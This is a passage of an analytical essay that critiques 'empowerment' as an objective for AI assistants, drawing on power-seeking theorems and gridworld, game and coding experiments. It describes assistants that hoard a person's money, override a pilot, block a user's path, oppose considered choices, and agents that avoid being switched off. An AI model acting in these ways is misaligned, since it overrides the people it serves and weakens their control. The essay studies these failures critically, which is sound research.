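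A commenter called JenniferRM asked how the AI would react if, after 500 years of life, she decided to die. Cannell answered that an AI that optimised only for her empowerment would oppose her ever giving up, though by then she might be so powerful that its opposition no longer mattered. She replied that the design has failed if she has to overpower the AI, or negotiate with it, to get something she might validly want. Cannell thinks a well-designed AI should prevent suicide, and many people would agree. But JenniferRM pointed out that the AI would also object to any smaller reduction in her power, and Cannell's answer to this is weaker. He said that she would not need to negotiate because the AI aims to give her more choice, yet he had already accepted that it would oppose some of her choices.

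Cannell expects the AI to hand over control eventually. He thinks it might even conclude that the best use of all its computing power was to give it to people, and that it had no further reason to exist. Until then, he expects an AI that works for people and one that works for itself to follow very similar plans, because both begin by gathering resources. He calls this probably bad news, since it would be hard to tell the two AIs apart by what they say or do.

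Suppose the assistant can earn 10 per cent a year on the person's $100,000, while the person could earn only 4 per cent. After twenty years, the money would have grown to about $673,000 with the assistant, compared with about $219,000 with the person. An assistant that counts only the person's empowerment in year twenty therefore has a reason to keep the money until then. In the meantime, the person might have no way to tell whether it planned to return the money.

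## Do a patient person's goals come to the same thing as more options?

Cannell's main defence of the empowerment objective is that it serves any patient person's goals. Someone who hopes to found a hospital in thirty years and someone who hopes to visit other planets would both do well to start by gaining health, money, knowledge and influence. He argues that if people care enough about the distant future, an assistant that builds up these means is already doing what they want. If he is right, the assistant would conflict with a person over dinners and holidays only to the extent that the person is impatient.

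### The convergence argument

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same early steps. Cannell proposes a mathematical version. Suppose a person scores each future state of the world according to their values and adds up the scores with a discount factor γ. A second sum replaces each score with the person's empowerment in that state. Cannell claims that as γ approaches 1, the best plan for the second sum becomes the best plan for the first. He writes that all agents with a discount factor of 1 are in a sense indistinguishable, because their best plans are all to "take control of the universe".

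He accepts that the claim holds for a wide class of values but not all, and that it fails for someone who wants to die. It also leaves out people's short-term wants, which he would handle separately.

Steiner had compared the process to rivers that all run into one ocean, where the water no longer shows where it started. Cannell replied that the water flows the other way, with different people passing through the same few good early plans and then branching out towards different futures.

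Cannell makes two claims in his reply, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. The first is that patient people with different goals should start in similar ways. The second is that an assistant can pursue empowerment in place of those goals for as long as it operates. He needs the second claim because an assistant with this objective keeps pursuing it after the early steps.

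### Power as an average over many goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved some of the best-known results on the first claim. They use Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between states. The current state and the agent's action determine how likely each next state is. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number. For a reward function *R*, the optimal value *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the highest total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent can expect when it starts in state *s*.

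In everyday speech, as *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* puts it, power often means the ability to achieve goals in general. Turner and colleagues therefore average the optimal value over many reward functions, and write their measure in capitals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

They subtract *R*(*s*), the reward of the current state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into a weighted average of later rewards, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

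For example, suppose a person in a four-room house can stay where they are or move to any other room in one step, and the reward of each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The highest of four such numbers is 0.8 on average, so the person's POWER is 0.8. Someone who can never leave one room has a POWER of 0.5. The first person's empowerment would be 2 bits, and the second person's would be 0 bits.

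The two measures give the same answer about the house, but they can differ elsewhere. Turner and colleagues give one case in which empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps, so it never settles as the horizon grows. In another, empowerment is the same in two environments at every horizon, even though only one lets the agent choose its intermediate and final states independently of each other. POWER gives a sensible answer in both cases. A theorem about POWER therefore may not hold for empowerment.

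Subtracting the current reward also matters for the accumulation problem. When a person eats a good dinner, POWER leaves out the enjoyment because it belongs to their current state. Dinners they might have tomorrow do count, but each stops counting once they are eating it. An assistant that tried to keep a person's POWER high at all times would never give credit for an enjoyment while it was happening.

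Cannell also makes an argument that fits POWER well. People's values are complex and change over time, so errors in any model of them grow. An assistant that accounts for this must allow for a very wide spread of goals the person might have in future, and he says that optimising for empowerment is equivalent to optimising for that spread.

This is a good reason to keep options open while nobody knows which will matter. Suppose that a banknote could buy any one of four things, and that the person will find out at noon how much they would enjoy each. Again let the four values be random numbers between 0 and 1. If the person has to buy something before noon, they get 0.5 on average. If they wait and then buy the best of the four, they get 0.8 on average. But they gain the extra 0.3 only if they buy something, and if the assistant talks them out of buying anything at noon, they get 0. Uncertainty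 about what a person will want is therefore a reason to wait for their choice, but not to oppose it once they have made it.

### What the theorems prove

A small example shows how Turner and colleagues count goals. A person must go through one of two doors and then stay for good in a room behind it. Door A leads to one room, and door B leads to two, from which the person can choose. Rewards of 10, 5 and 1 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. Door A is better in the two assignments that put the 10 behind it, and door B is better in the other four.

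Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare two actions, where the possibilities after the first include a relabelled copy of all the possibilities after the second. For any reward function, if we consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, the first action is optimal in at least as many shuffles as the second. The proof pairs each shuffle that favours the second action with a different one that favours the first, obtained by swapping the right rewards. The result holds for every discount factor, but few environments have the symmetry it requires.

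Another of their theorems applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of a smaller set, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, then for most shuffles these agents end up in the larger set. It follows that under most reward functions, they do best to avoid any one state they cannot leave, such as being switched off or the end of the game in Pac-Man.

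"Most" here means at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the figure to at least three-quarters in a small example. In that example, the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off.

The theorems assume that the agent plans perfectly and can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks and systems rarely meet these conditions. Even under these assumptions, the theorems prove much less than Cannell's second claim.

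Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents, whose discount factors are close to 1, tend to accumulate resources. They also show that the action leading to more POWER can be suboptimal for most goals. In one small environment, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only one third when rewards are random. POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can raise it even if the other action is better for most goals.

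The theorem about endless futures also uses "patience" in an unusual sense, to describe an agent that cares only about the average value it gets per day. A dinner worth 100 adds 1 to the average over 100 days and 0.01 to the average over 10,000 days. Over an endless future it adds nothing, and neither does anything else that happens only once, so the agent is indifferent to any individual pleasure.

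### From most goals to one person's goals

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises the use of such theorems to argue that AI systems will disempower humanity. He finds that the theorems often prove less than the argument needs, and that they assume very little about what designers would choose. He also objects to models of agents that are clever enough to take over the world but too simple to consider reasons against it. Cannell instead uses convergence as a reason to trust an assistant, but some of the same objections apply.

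Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Power can be useful for most of a person's goals and still not be worth what they would have to give up to get or keep it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, $5,000 in the bank would be useful for nearly everything a person might later want to do, but they may still prefer to spend it on a holiday.

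He also questions whether counting shuffles can predict what a particular agent will do. An agent acts on its actual goals, including any uncertainty about them, not on the goals it would have if someone shuffled its rewards. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most shuffles of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her. Similarly, a person whose favourite room is behind door A should go through door A, although door B is better in four shuffles out of six. But an assistant that maximises their empowerment would send them through door B, because it leads to two reachable rooms and so gives them 1 bit of empowerment instead of 0.

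In another example, Thorstad replaces the single state of being switched off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about keeping options open implies that most shuffles favour entering it. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike can no longer settle the matter by counting states. Empowerment has the same weakness. A person shut in a cell with a six-digit combination lock that opens nothing can put the lock into a million positions, which gives them almost 20 bits of empowerment, while a person with free use of four rooms has only 2.

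Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some shuffles of its rewards may be more likely than others. Their theorems are best read as statements about an agent whose goals nobody knows. An assistant rarely knows so little about a person's goals, since it can see how the person lives and ask what they want.

### The same first step, a different plan

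We can test Cannell's second claim directly by using the savings model to describe a person with no impatience. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the person has wealth *W* and *N* years left, earns no interest and doesn't want to leave anything behind. They want to maximize log *c*₀ + log *c*₁ + …, and the amounts they spend must add up to *W*. If they planned to spend more in one year than in another, moving a little money from the first to the second would increase the sum of logs. Their best plan is therefore to spend *W*/*N* every year.

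| Years left | Spent in the first year | Spent by halfway | Spent by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |

The assistant's plan is still for the person to spend nothing until the last year. The first column of percentages supports Cannell, because a person with 1,000 years ahead wants to keep 99.9 per cent of their wealth this year, and the assistant would keep all of it. Halfway through those years, though, the person wants to have spent half their wealth, while under the assistant's plan they would have spent none.

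Letting the assistant replan each year doesn't help. The person wants to spend a twentieth of what they have when they have twenty years left, a tenth when they have ten, and half when they have two. Each time, the assistant's best first step is to save everything, so the assistant and the person nearly agree at the start but agree less as the person ages.

The person can lose a great deal by following the assistant's plan. Suppose the value of spending *c* in a year is √*c*, since under the logarithm a single year without spending would be infinitely bad. Spending equally each year is still best. A person with $100,000 and twenty years then gets 20 × √5,000, or about 1,414. If they follow the assistant's plan, spending nothing for nineteen years and everything in the last, they get √100,000, or about 316, which is 22 per cent as much. Over 1,000 years, they get only 3 per cent as much. As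 the horizon grows, the first steps of the two plans become more alike, but the assistant's plan as a whole gives the person a smaller share of the value they could have had.

Patient people have better reasons to accumulate when their savings earn a return. Suppose the person with twenty years, no impatience and the same square-root values earns 7 per cent a year. They spend about $2,400 in the first year, and their wealth grows to about $130,000 after ten years. They then draw it down, spending the last $32,000 or so in the final year. Under the empowerment plan, the money keeps growing and reaches about $362,000 at the start of the final year.

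Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, a branch of economics that studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, as an earlier study of convergence. Drivers with different destinations may all do well to take a turnpike, or toll road, for a long journey, but each of them has to leave it to arrive. Cannell's argument gives people with different goals a reason to accumulate resources, but an assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to stop accumulating them and spend them on those goals.

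### The wine that nobody drinks

The problem gets worse if there is no last year. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which never stops improving, and asked when one should drink it (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Whatever date a person picks, a later one would be better. But someone who always waits for a better date never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any date.

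A discount factor γ below 1 solves the puzzle. Suppose the wine is worth *t* after *t* years. Its discounted value is γᵗ × *t*, which is highest after about 1/(1 − γ) years. A person opens the bottle after about 20 years if γ is 0.95, about 100 years if it is 0.99, and about 1,000 years if it is 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the best date gets later without limit, and at γ = 1 there is no best date.

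Savings behave in the same way. A person who doesn't discount the future, earns no interest and values each year's spending at its square root gets a total value of √(*NW*) by dividing savings of *W* equally over *N* years. With $100,000, the total is about 1,414 over twenty years and 10,000 over a thousand. Any plan that spends the money is worse than one that spreads it more thinly, but spreading it equally over an endless future means spending nothing in any year, which gives a total of 0. So in the limit that Cannell's argument depends on, a person may have no best plan for empowerment to match. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming finitely many states, which rules out a wine that improves for ever.

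Investing can lead to a similar disaster. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine a man in Purgatory. God offers him two future days in Heaven if he spends tomorrow in Hell, and he accepts, since a day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell first, and he accepts again. Each bargain is good by itself, but he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues say his mistake is judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

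Arntzenius and colleagues think that even someone who avoids this mistake can end up badly off. In another of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve loses her place in the Garden only if she takes infinitely many of them. Each piece is worth taking, whatever she does about the others. If she decides about one piece at a time and can't influence her later decisions, they conclude that she is rationally required to take them all. She could avoid this if she were able to bind herself in advance, for example to take a million pieces and stop. No number is best, but any large number would do well.

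Someone with a bottle of EverBetter Wine could avoid endless postponement in the same way, by committing to open it in, say, year 30. An assistant that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to prevent this, because a binding commitment removes options, and so does drinking the wine. The person ranks never opening the bottle below every other outcome, but the assistant's score is highest if the bottle stays shut.

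### Goals that require giving up options

Some goals conflict with empowerment no matter how patient the person is. Stephen Zhao, who raised the submarine trip in a comment on Cannell's essay, also mentioned environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. His point was that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even if this leaves them with fewer options. He had considered a research project on human empowerment, and this problem was one reason he did not start it. He also cited an experiment in which an assistant that gave empowerment too much weight kept a spacecraft hovering when its pilot needed to land.

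Cannell's reply about the submarine trip, that the tourists convert money into knowledge and a story, doesn't fit the protest very well. A protester may make friends and gain a reputation, but they want the forest to be standing in a hundred years. They may be far more patient than most people. They give up their freedom to move because they care about a distant future when they will have no options themselves.

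Gifts raise the same difficulty. A grandmother who puts $50,000 into a trust for a newborn grandchild is thinking decades ahead, but she reduces her own options the day she signs. Cannell recognises that people are partly altruistic, and says it would be wrong to maximise only the selfish empowerment of one person's brain. He would have the AI empower humanity, or agents in general. On that measure the gift may not reduce empowerment, because the grandchild gains what the grandmother loses. But giving the $50,000 to a stranger who could do more with it may be better on the same measure, and the grandmother wants to give it to her grandchild. Empowering more people does not help the protester either, unless someone's options depend on that forest.

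The most serious case is a decision to die. Zhao considers it the clearest example of a conflict between empowerment and what a person wants. Cannell, who thinks that an AI should prevent suicide, sees the same case as support for empowerment. He imagines a contented man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a tumour in his brain. The man would have wanted protection from this beforehand, and would probably accept a cure afterwards. Cannell adds that most people who want to die, and perhaps nearly all, would choose to end their suffering without dying if they could.

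This is convincing where illness or despair has changed what someone wants and help could change it back. It is much weaker for a person with a terminal illness and a settled, carefully considered wish to die, whose suffering no treatment can relieve. Cannell's argument relies on an alternative that this person doesn't have. Another commenter replied that several countries permit euthanasia, and that in some situations it is the moral choice. Its legality doesn't prove it is right, and many people believe it is wrong. But those who accept it, and many who don't, see a difference between a considered decision at the end of life and a crisis in which someone needs protection. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, because empowerment falls to zero at death in both cases.

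A less contested decision raises the same problem. Suppose a dying woman declines a last course of chemotherapy, which might give her another two months, because she would rather spend her remaining weeks at home. The treatment would keep more options open to her, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to argue for it.

### Would longer lives make people patient enough?

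Cannell expects the conflict to shrink as technology improves. He thinks death limits how patient people can be, and that people who no longer had to die would have lower discount rates, which would keep falling. He also believes discounting arises from uncertainty about the future, so people would discount less if they became better at foreseeing and steering events.

This is partly plausible. Suppose a person discounts the future only because they have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year. Their discount factor is then 0.99, and in the logarithmic savings model they spend 1 per cent of their wealth a year. If medicine cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, their discount factor rises to 0.999 and they spend 0.1 per cent a year.

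But they also have more years in which to spend. They can expect to live another 100 years at the higher risk and 1,000 years at the lower, and in both cases they will have spent about 63 per cent of their original wealth by the end of that time. Expecting a longer life makes the person spend more slowly, but it doesn't make them want to hold on to everything, as the assistant's plan requires.

Cannell's forecast is also about people who do not yet exist, but an assistant has to serve people alive today. An 85-year-old with $100,000, ten years left and no impatience wants to spend $10,000 this year. Someone equally patient with the same savings and a thousand years left would spend $100.

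## What have experiments with such assistants shown?

So far, the conflict over spending has come from a formula and a few small models. Researchers have also built assistants with empowerment objectives and tested them in video games, in a code editor and, most often, in gridworlds, which are simulated mazes made of squares. Heitzig and Potham also used a gridworld to test an assistant that counts attainable goals. None of the tasks below gives the person money or any other lasting resource to save or spend, so they test the accumulation argument only indirectly. In several of them, though, the person has to give up options to get what they want.

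### Clearing a path and landing a spacecraft

Yuqing Du and colleagues tested an empowering assistant with human users in *AvE*. The assistant learns by trial and error, and its reward has two parts:

*R* = *R*₀ + *c* × *E*

*R*₀ covers anything else the designer wants, such as avoiding collisions. *E* is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and *c* is the weight the designer gives it.

In the first task, a simulated person tries to walk to a goal square, but blocks too heavy for them to move are in the way. The assistant can move the blocks and see the person, but it can't see the goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulates 1,000 sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of different arrangements in which the person and the blocks end up. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that guesses the goal from the person's movements.

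When the person started in the centre of the grid with a block on each side, the empowering assistant got them to the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. The guessing assistant also succeeded every time when it had two candidate goals and one was right. It was faster in that case, at 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when neither candidate was right, and to 50 per cent when it treated every square as a possible goal. It failed by putting a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, and neither of them moved again. An empowering assistant would have moved the block away, because that gives the person one more square to stand on.

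The second task was Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program receives the craft's position and movement and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags, and it can replace the player's inputs with its own. Du and colleagues compared a copilot rewarded for successful landings with one that also earned a bonus for empowerment, with *c* set to 0.001. Calculating channel capacity would have taken too long during play, so they used a rough substitute. From each state, the program simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied.

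Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed in 33 per cent of rounds with the empowerment bonus and in 17 per cent without it. Their comments suggest the bonus made the craft steadier but gave them less control over sideways movement. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

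Results with simulated pilots were similar. One that took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed in 30.7 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 8.5 per cent without it. Another, which kept repeating its previous action, did about equally well with or without the bonus.

These results depend on keeping the weight *c* small. As *c* rose, the copilot concentrated more on keeping the craft stable, and when *c* was too high it tended to override the player and hover, which made landing impossible. *AvE* reports this as a limitation of pure empowerment. Du and colleagues consider the landing reward necessary in this task, and they acknowledge that empowerment is a misleading objective when the person must lose some of it to reach a goal, such as one inside a tunnel. The 33 per cent figure comes from a copilot that was also rewarded for landing, so it is weak evidence about one that maximises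 empowerment alone.

Zhao cited this experiment in his exchange with Cannell. A craft has fewer possible movements as it nears the ground, so a copilot that maximises only empowerment has an incentive to stay in the air. Cannell replied that nearly every machine-learning system fails at some settings, and that the game is too short to be much evidence about the real world. He said hovering maximises only "myopic" empowerment. He imagined a craft with limited fuel, whose crew would die in a crash but could continue their mission for years after a safe landing. An assistant that maximised empowerment over a long enough period would then land the craft.

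Zhao did not accept that the settings were the whole problem. He argued that the copilot is a counterexample to supporters' claim that human empowerment is safe to maximise, because putting too much weight on empowerment made the copilot worse.

Cannell is right that a copilot can't take account of what happens after landing if the game ends there. But his example works because landing gives the crew years of further options. A pilot coming home from their last flight also wants to land, and a longer horizon would not give the copilot the missing reason to help them.

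### A helper at the entrance to a dead end

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a task very like the tunnel. A simulated "leader" shares a grid with a helper and has learned to walk to an apple at the end of a narrow dead end. The leader can get the apple without help, but the helper can stop it by standing in the entrance.

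The helper can see whether the apple is still there, but it doesn't know that the leader wants it. It tries to increase the leader's "choice", which Franzmeyer and colleagues measure either as the number of states the leader might reach in *n* steps, given how it tends to behave, or as the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps. When each action has only one possible outcome, the entropy version equals the influence of the leader's usual actions, so it is close to effective empowerment. The helper adds up the leader's choice over all future steps with a discount factor. The researchers tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7.

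With the higher discount factor and a short horizon, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had little choice inside. When the horizon was long, the helper moved to a distant square and the leader got the apple. The long horizon and higher discount factor also worked best in a second maze, where a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch.

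A simple count suggests why the horizon matters. Suppose a room has four rows of five squares, and a corridor of five more squares leads from one corner to an apple. At each step, the leader can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is. The table shows how many squares the leader can reach, ignoring the one the helper occupies.

| Where the leader is | Within 3 steps | Within 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
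| Middle of the room, corridor open | 18 | 25 |
| Middle of the room, corridor blocked | 18 | 20 |
| End of the corridor | 4 | 25 |

A helper that looks three steps ahead calculates that the leader's options will fall from 18 squares to 4 if the leader walks to the apple, and the helper loses nothing by blocking the corridor. Within twelve steps, the leader can enter the corridor and come out again, so a helper that looks that far ahead calculates that blocking it would remove five squares from the leader's options.

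Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method from *AvE* in the dead end and found the opposite pattern. It let the leader pass when the horizon was 1 step and blocked the leader when the horizon was 3 or 12. They suspect that the method's practical estimate mixes the helper's own options with the leader's. If they are right, a longer horizon helps only when the assistant measures the leader's options separately from its own.

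A short horizon did no harm in two other tasks, where more choice usually meant more success. In one, a leader and a helper could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it. In the other, helpers protected a leader from pursuers. The helpers looked just one step ahead and were rewarded only for how evenly the leader's next action was spread over the possible ones. In the apple task, they did about as well as helpers given the leader's own reward. In the chase, they did better, perhaps because they got feedback at every step, while helpers given the leader's reward were penalised only when a pursuer caught it. A cornered leader has few options and is also about to lose, so rewarding helpers for its options, however these are measured, also rewards them for protecting it.

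### When looking further ahead helps, and when it hurts

The leader loses options only while it is in the dead end. Many real choices reduce a person's options for years, and the effect of a longer horizon then depends on what the person gets in return.

Suppose a person has 4 bits of empowerment each year. A three-year degree would reduce this to 1 bit a year while they study and raise it to 6 bits a year afterwards. A trip round the world would cost half their savings and, under the logarithmic rule, lower their empowerment by 1 bit in every year. For simplicity, assume the trip brings no new skills or friends. The table shows how each choice would change the score of an assistant that adds up the person's empowerment without discounting.

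| Years the assistant counts | Degree | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 bits | −1 bit |
| 3 | −9 bits | −3 bits |
| 10 | +5 bits | −10 bits |
| 30 | +45 bits | −30 bits |

An assistant that looks three years ahead opposes both the degree and the trip. One that looks ten years ahead supports the degree, because the person gives up options now to have more later. The person wants the trip for its own sake, and the options lost to it never come back, so the assistant with the longer horizon objects to it more than three times as strongly.

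In this example, no single horizon makes the assistant favour both the trip and the degree. If the designer credits the trip with 5 bits for the person's enjoyment, the assistant favours the trip only when it counts fewer than five years, and the degree only when it counts at least eight.

Zhao saw the same difficulty with any fixed cut-off. If it is too short, the assistant is short-sighted, and if it is too long, the assistant "stops you from ever spending your money". He thought the cut-off might have to vary with the situation, which would be hard to build.

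The leader can eat the apple in the dead end and still walk wherever it likes, so the apple does not raise this difficulty. A closer test of accumulation would make the leader buy the apple with a coin that could otherwise open a door. If the argument about spending is right, a helper with a long horizon would then have more reason to block the way than one with a short horizon.

### Effective empowerment

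Vivek Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, set out to make empowerment practical in more complicated environments. Channel capacity is hard to compute there, so they use effective empowerment, which needs only a record of what the person does and what follows. It is the average value of

*I*(*A*₀; *S*⁺ | *s*₀) + γ *I*(*A*₁; *S*⁺ | *s*₁) + γ² *I*(*A*₂; *S*⁺ | *s*₂) + …

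Here *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *A*ₜ is the person's action in that state, and *S*⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, about ten on average when γ is 0.9. Each term measures how much the person's action reveals about the later state when both the person and the assistant behave as usual.

The researchers estimate these terms by training a neural network to identify which recorded state actually followed. The network does this once with information about the person's action and once without. If that information makes the true future state much easier to identify, the action must have influenced it strongly, and the assistant receives a large reward.

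Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this measure and what people want. For a γ close enough to 1,

√*E* ≤ (β/*e*) × *J*

*E* is effective empowerment, *e* is the constant 2.718…, and β measures how strongly the person favours better actions over worse ones. *J* is the person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals they might have. The inequality gives a lower bound on *J*. For example, if β is 1 and *E* is 0.01, *J* is at least 0.27.

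The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that the person can eventually reach every state. Neither assumption fits the accumulation problem well. As with the theorems of Turner and colleagues, an average over all possible goals can be high while one particular person does badly. In the savings model, someone who has spent half their money can never have all of it again, so they can't reach every state.

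Myers and colleagues repeated the task with the heavy blocks, using a γ of 0.9. With two blocks, their assistant ended up about as good as the one from *AvE*, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did far better, and the older assistant did worse than one that moved at random.

They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the part of the person. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

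| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | *AvE* | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. The researchers explain that it followed the person's lead because it was maximising the effect of the person's actions. This is attractive behaviour in an assistant, even if filling the other pot might have produced a meal sooner.

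In the block task, the assistant did much worse with a γ of 0, which made it always take the single most empowering step, than with a γ of 0.9, which let it look ahead. This is likely because the assistant sometimes has to make several moves before the person can get past. The delay is worthwhile here because the person ends up with more freedom and loses nothing permanently.

Myers and colleagues see the main risk of their method in choices that permanently remove some of a person's options. They point out that a family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children. Their experiments included no such choices and no human users.

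### Completing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues, applies effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start with useful code but then continue too far, writing a function the programmer did not intend. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

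The researchers reason that someone typing routine code has little influence on how the program turns out, because the code is predictable. The assistant can therefore write it for them without taking away any real control. To train the assistant, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that comes next, adding one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The assistant learns to suggest the longest passage whose overall probability stays above a threshold.

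For example, suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and the next four tokens have probabilities of 95, 95, 90 and 50 per cent. The first three together have a probability of about 81 per cent, and adding the fourth lowers it to about 41 per cent. The assistant learns to write three tokens and stop, leaving the fourth to the programmer.

The method corresponds to effective empowerment with γ set to 0. As a shortcut, it relies on the fact that the influence of the programmer's next token can't exceed its entropy, so text that is easy to predict must carry little influence. But text that is hard to predict may also carry little influence. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program.

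Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. One of their three assistant models more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative method. They then asked 18 people to work on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the trained assistant, and the other was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

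Of the 18 participants, 14 said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the empowerment assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from the empowerment assistant. Only 11 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

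The empowerment assistant also interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made 333, averaging 82. Some people may have liked it simply because its suggestions were fewer and shorter, regardless of the rule that made them so. The simulated tests give better evidence that the stopping rule matters, because they included alternatives with shorter suggestions and the empowerment assistant still solved more problems.

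This is the most practical success so far for an empowerment objective, but the assistant had no way to hoard, because it could only offer text that the programmer was free to ignore, and no reason to, because with a γ of 0 it did not plan ahead. An assistant with a γ of 0 is also indifferent to spending in the savings model. A version with a higher γ might behave differently, since each design decision rules out other programs the person could have written, and finishing the program rules out all the others.

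### What happens to other people

All these studies measure how well the assistant serves one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to someone else in the same space. It gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team has trouble finding one. Accumulating resources in this way reduces other people's options, whether or not the manager ever uses the rooms.

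The tests take place on a five-by-five grid with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and some boxes that get in their way. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, score a point and get a new goal. The assistant's reward is the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, added up over time with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. A program estimates this empowerment by trying each possible first move, simulating random moves after it, and comparing where the user ends up. The bystander does not count in the reward.

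After training, Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random. If it was lower, they counted the assistant as having disempowered the bystander in that layout. They ran this test in 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and repeated it with an assistant that infers the user's goal.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
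|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The empowering assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal until the end. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but left it there because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

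When both assistants could freeze the bystander, one that empowers the user was much less harmful than one that infers the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowering assistant gains little by freezing the bystander because its estimate of empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. A different way of estimating empowerment might remove that protection.

The percentages count any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. The program that generated the layouts also always started the user in a tight spot with boxes around them, so the figures describe situations in which the user needs help. The rate in ordinary shared spaces could be quite different.

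In a separate test with 110 layouts, the user and the bystander each had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of the layouts. The researchers then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the others, but the user scored fewer points. The sum weights both people equally, but other weights are possible, and Yang and colleagues see no objective way to choose them.

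A joint objective would give the scheduling assistant a reason to stop reserving rooms the manager doesn't need, but it still wouldn't reward the assistant for the meetings people hold in those rooms.

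## What would a human discount rate change?

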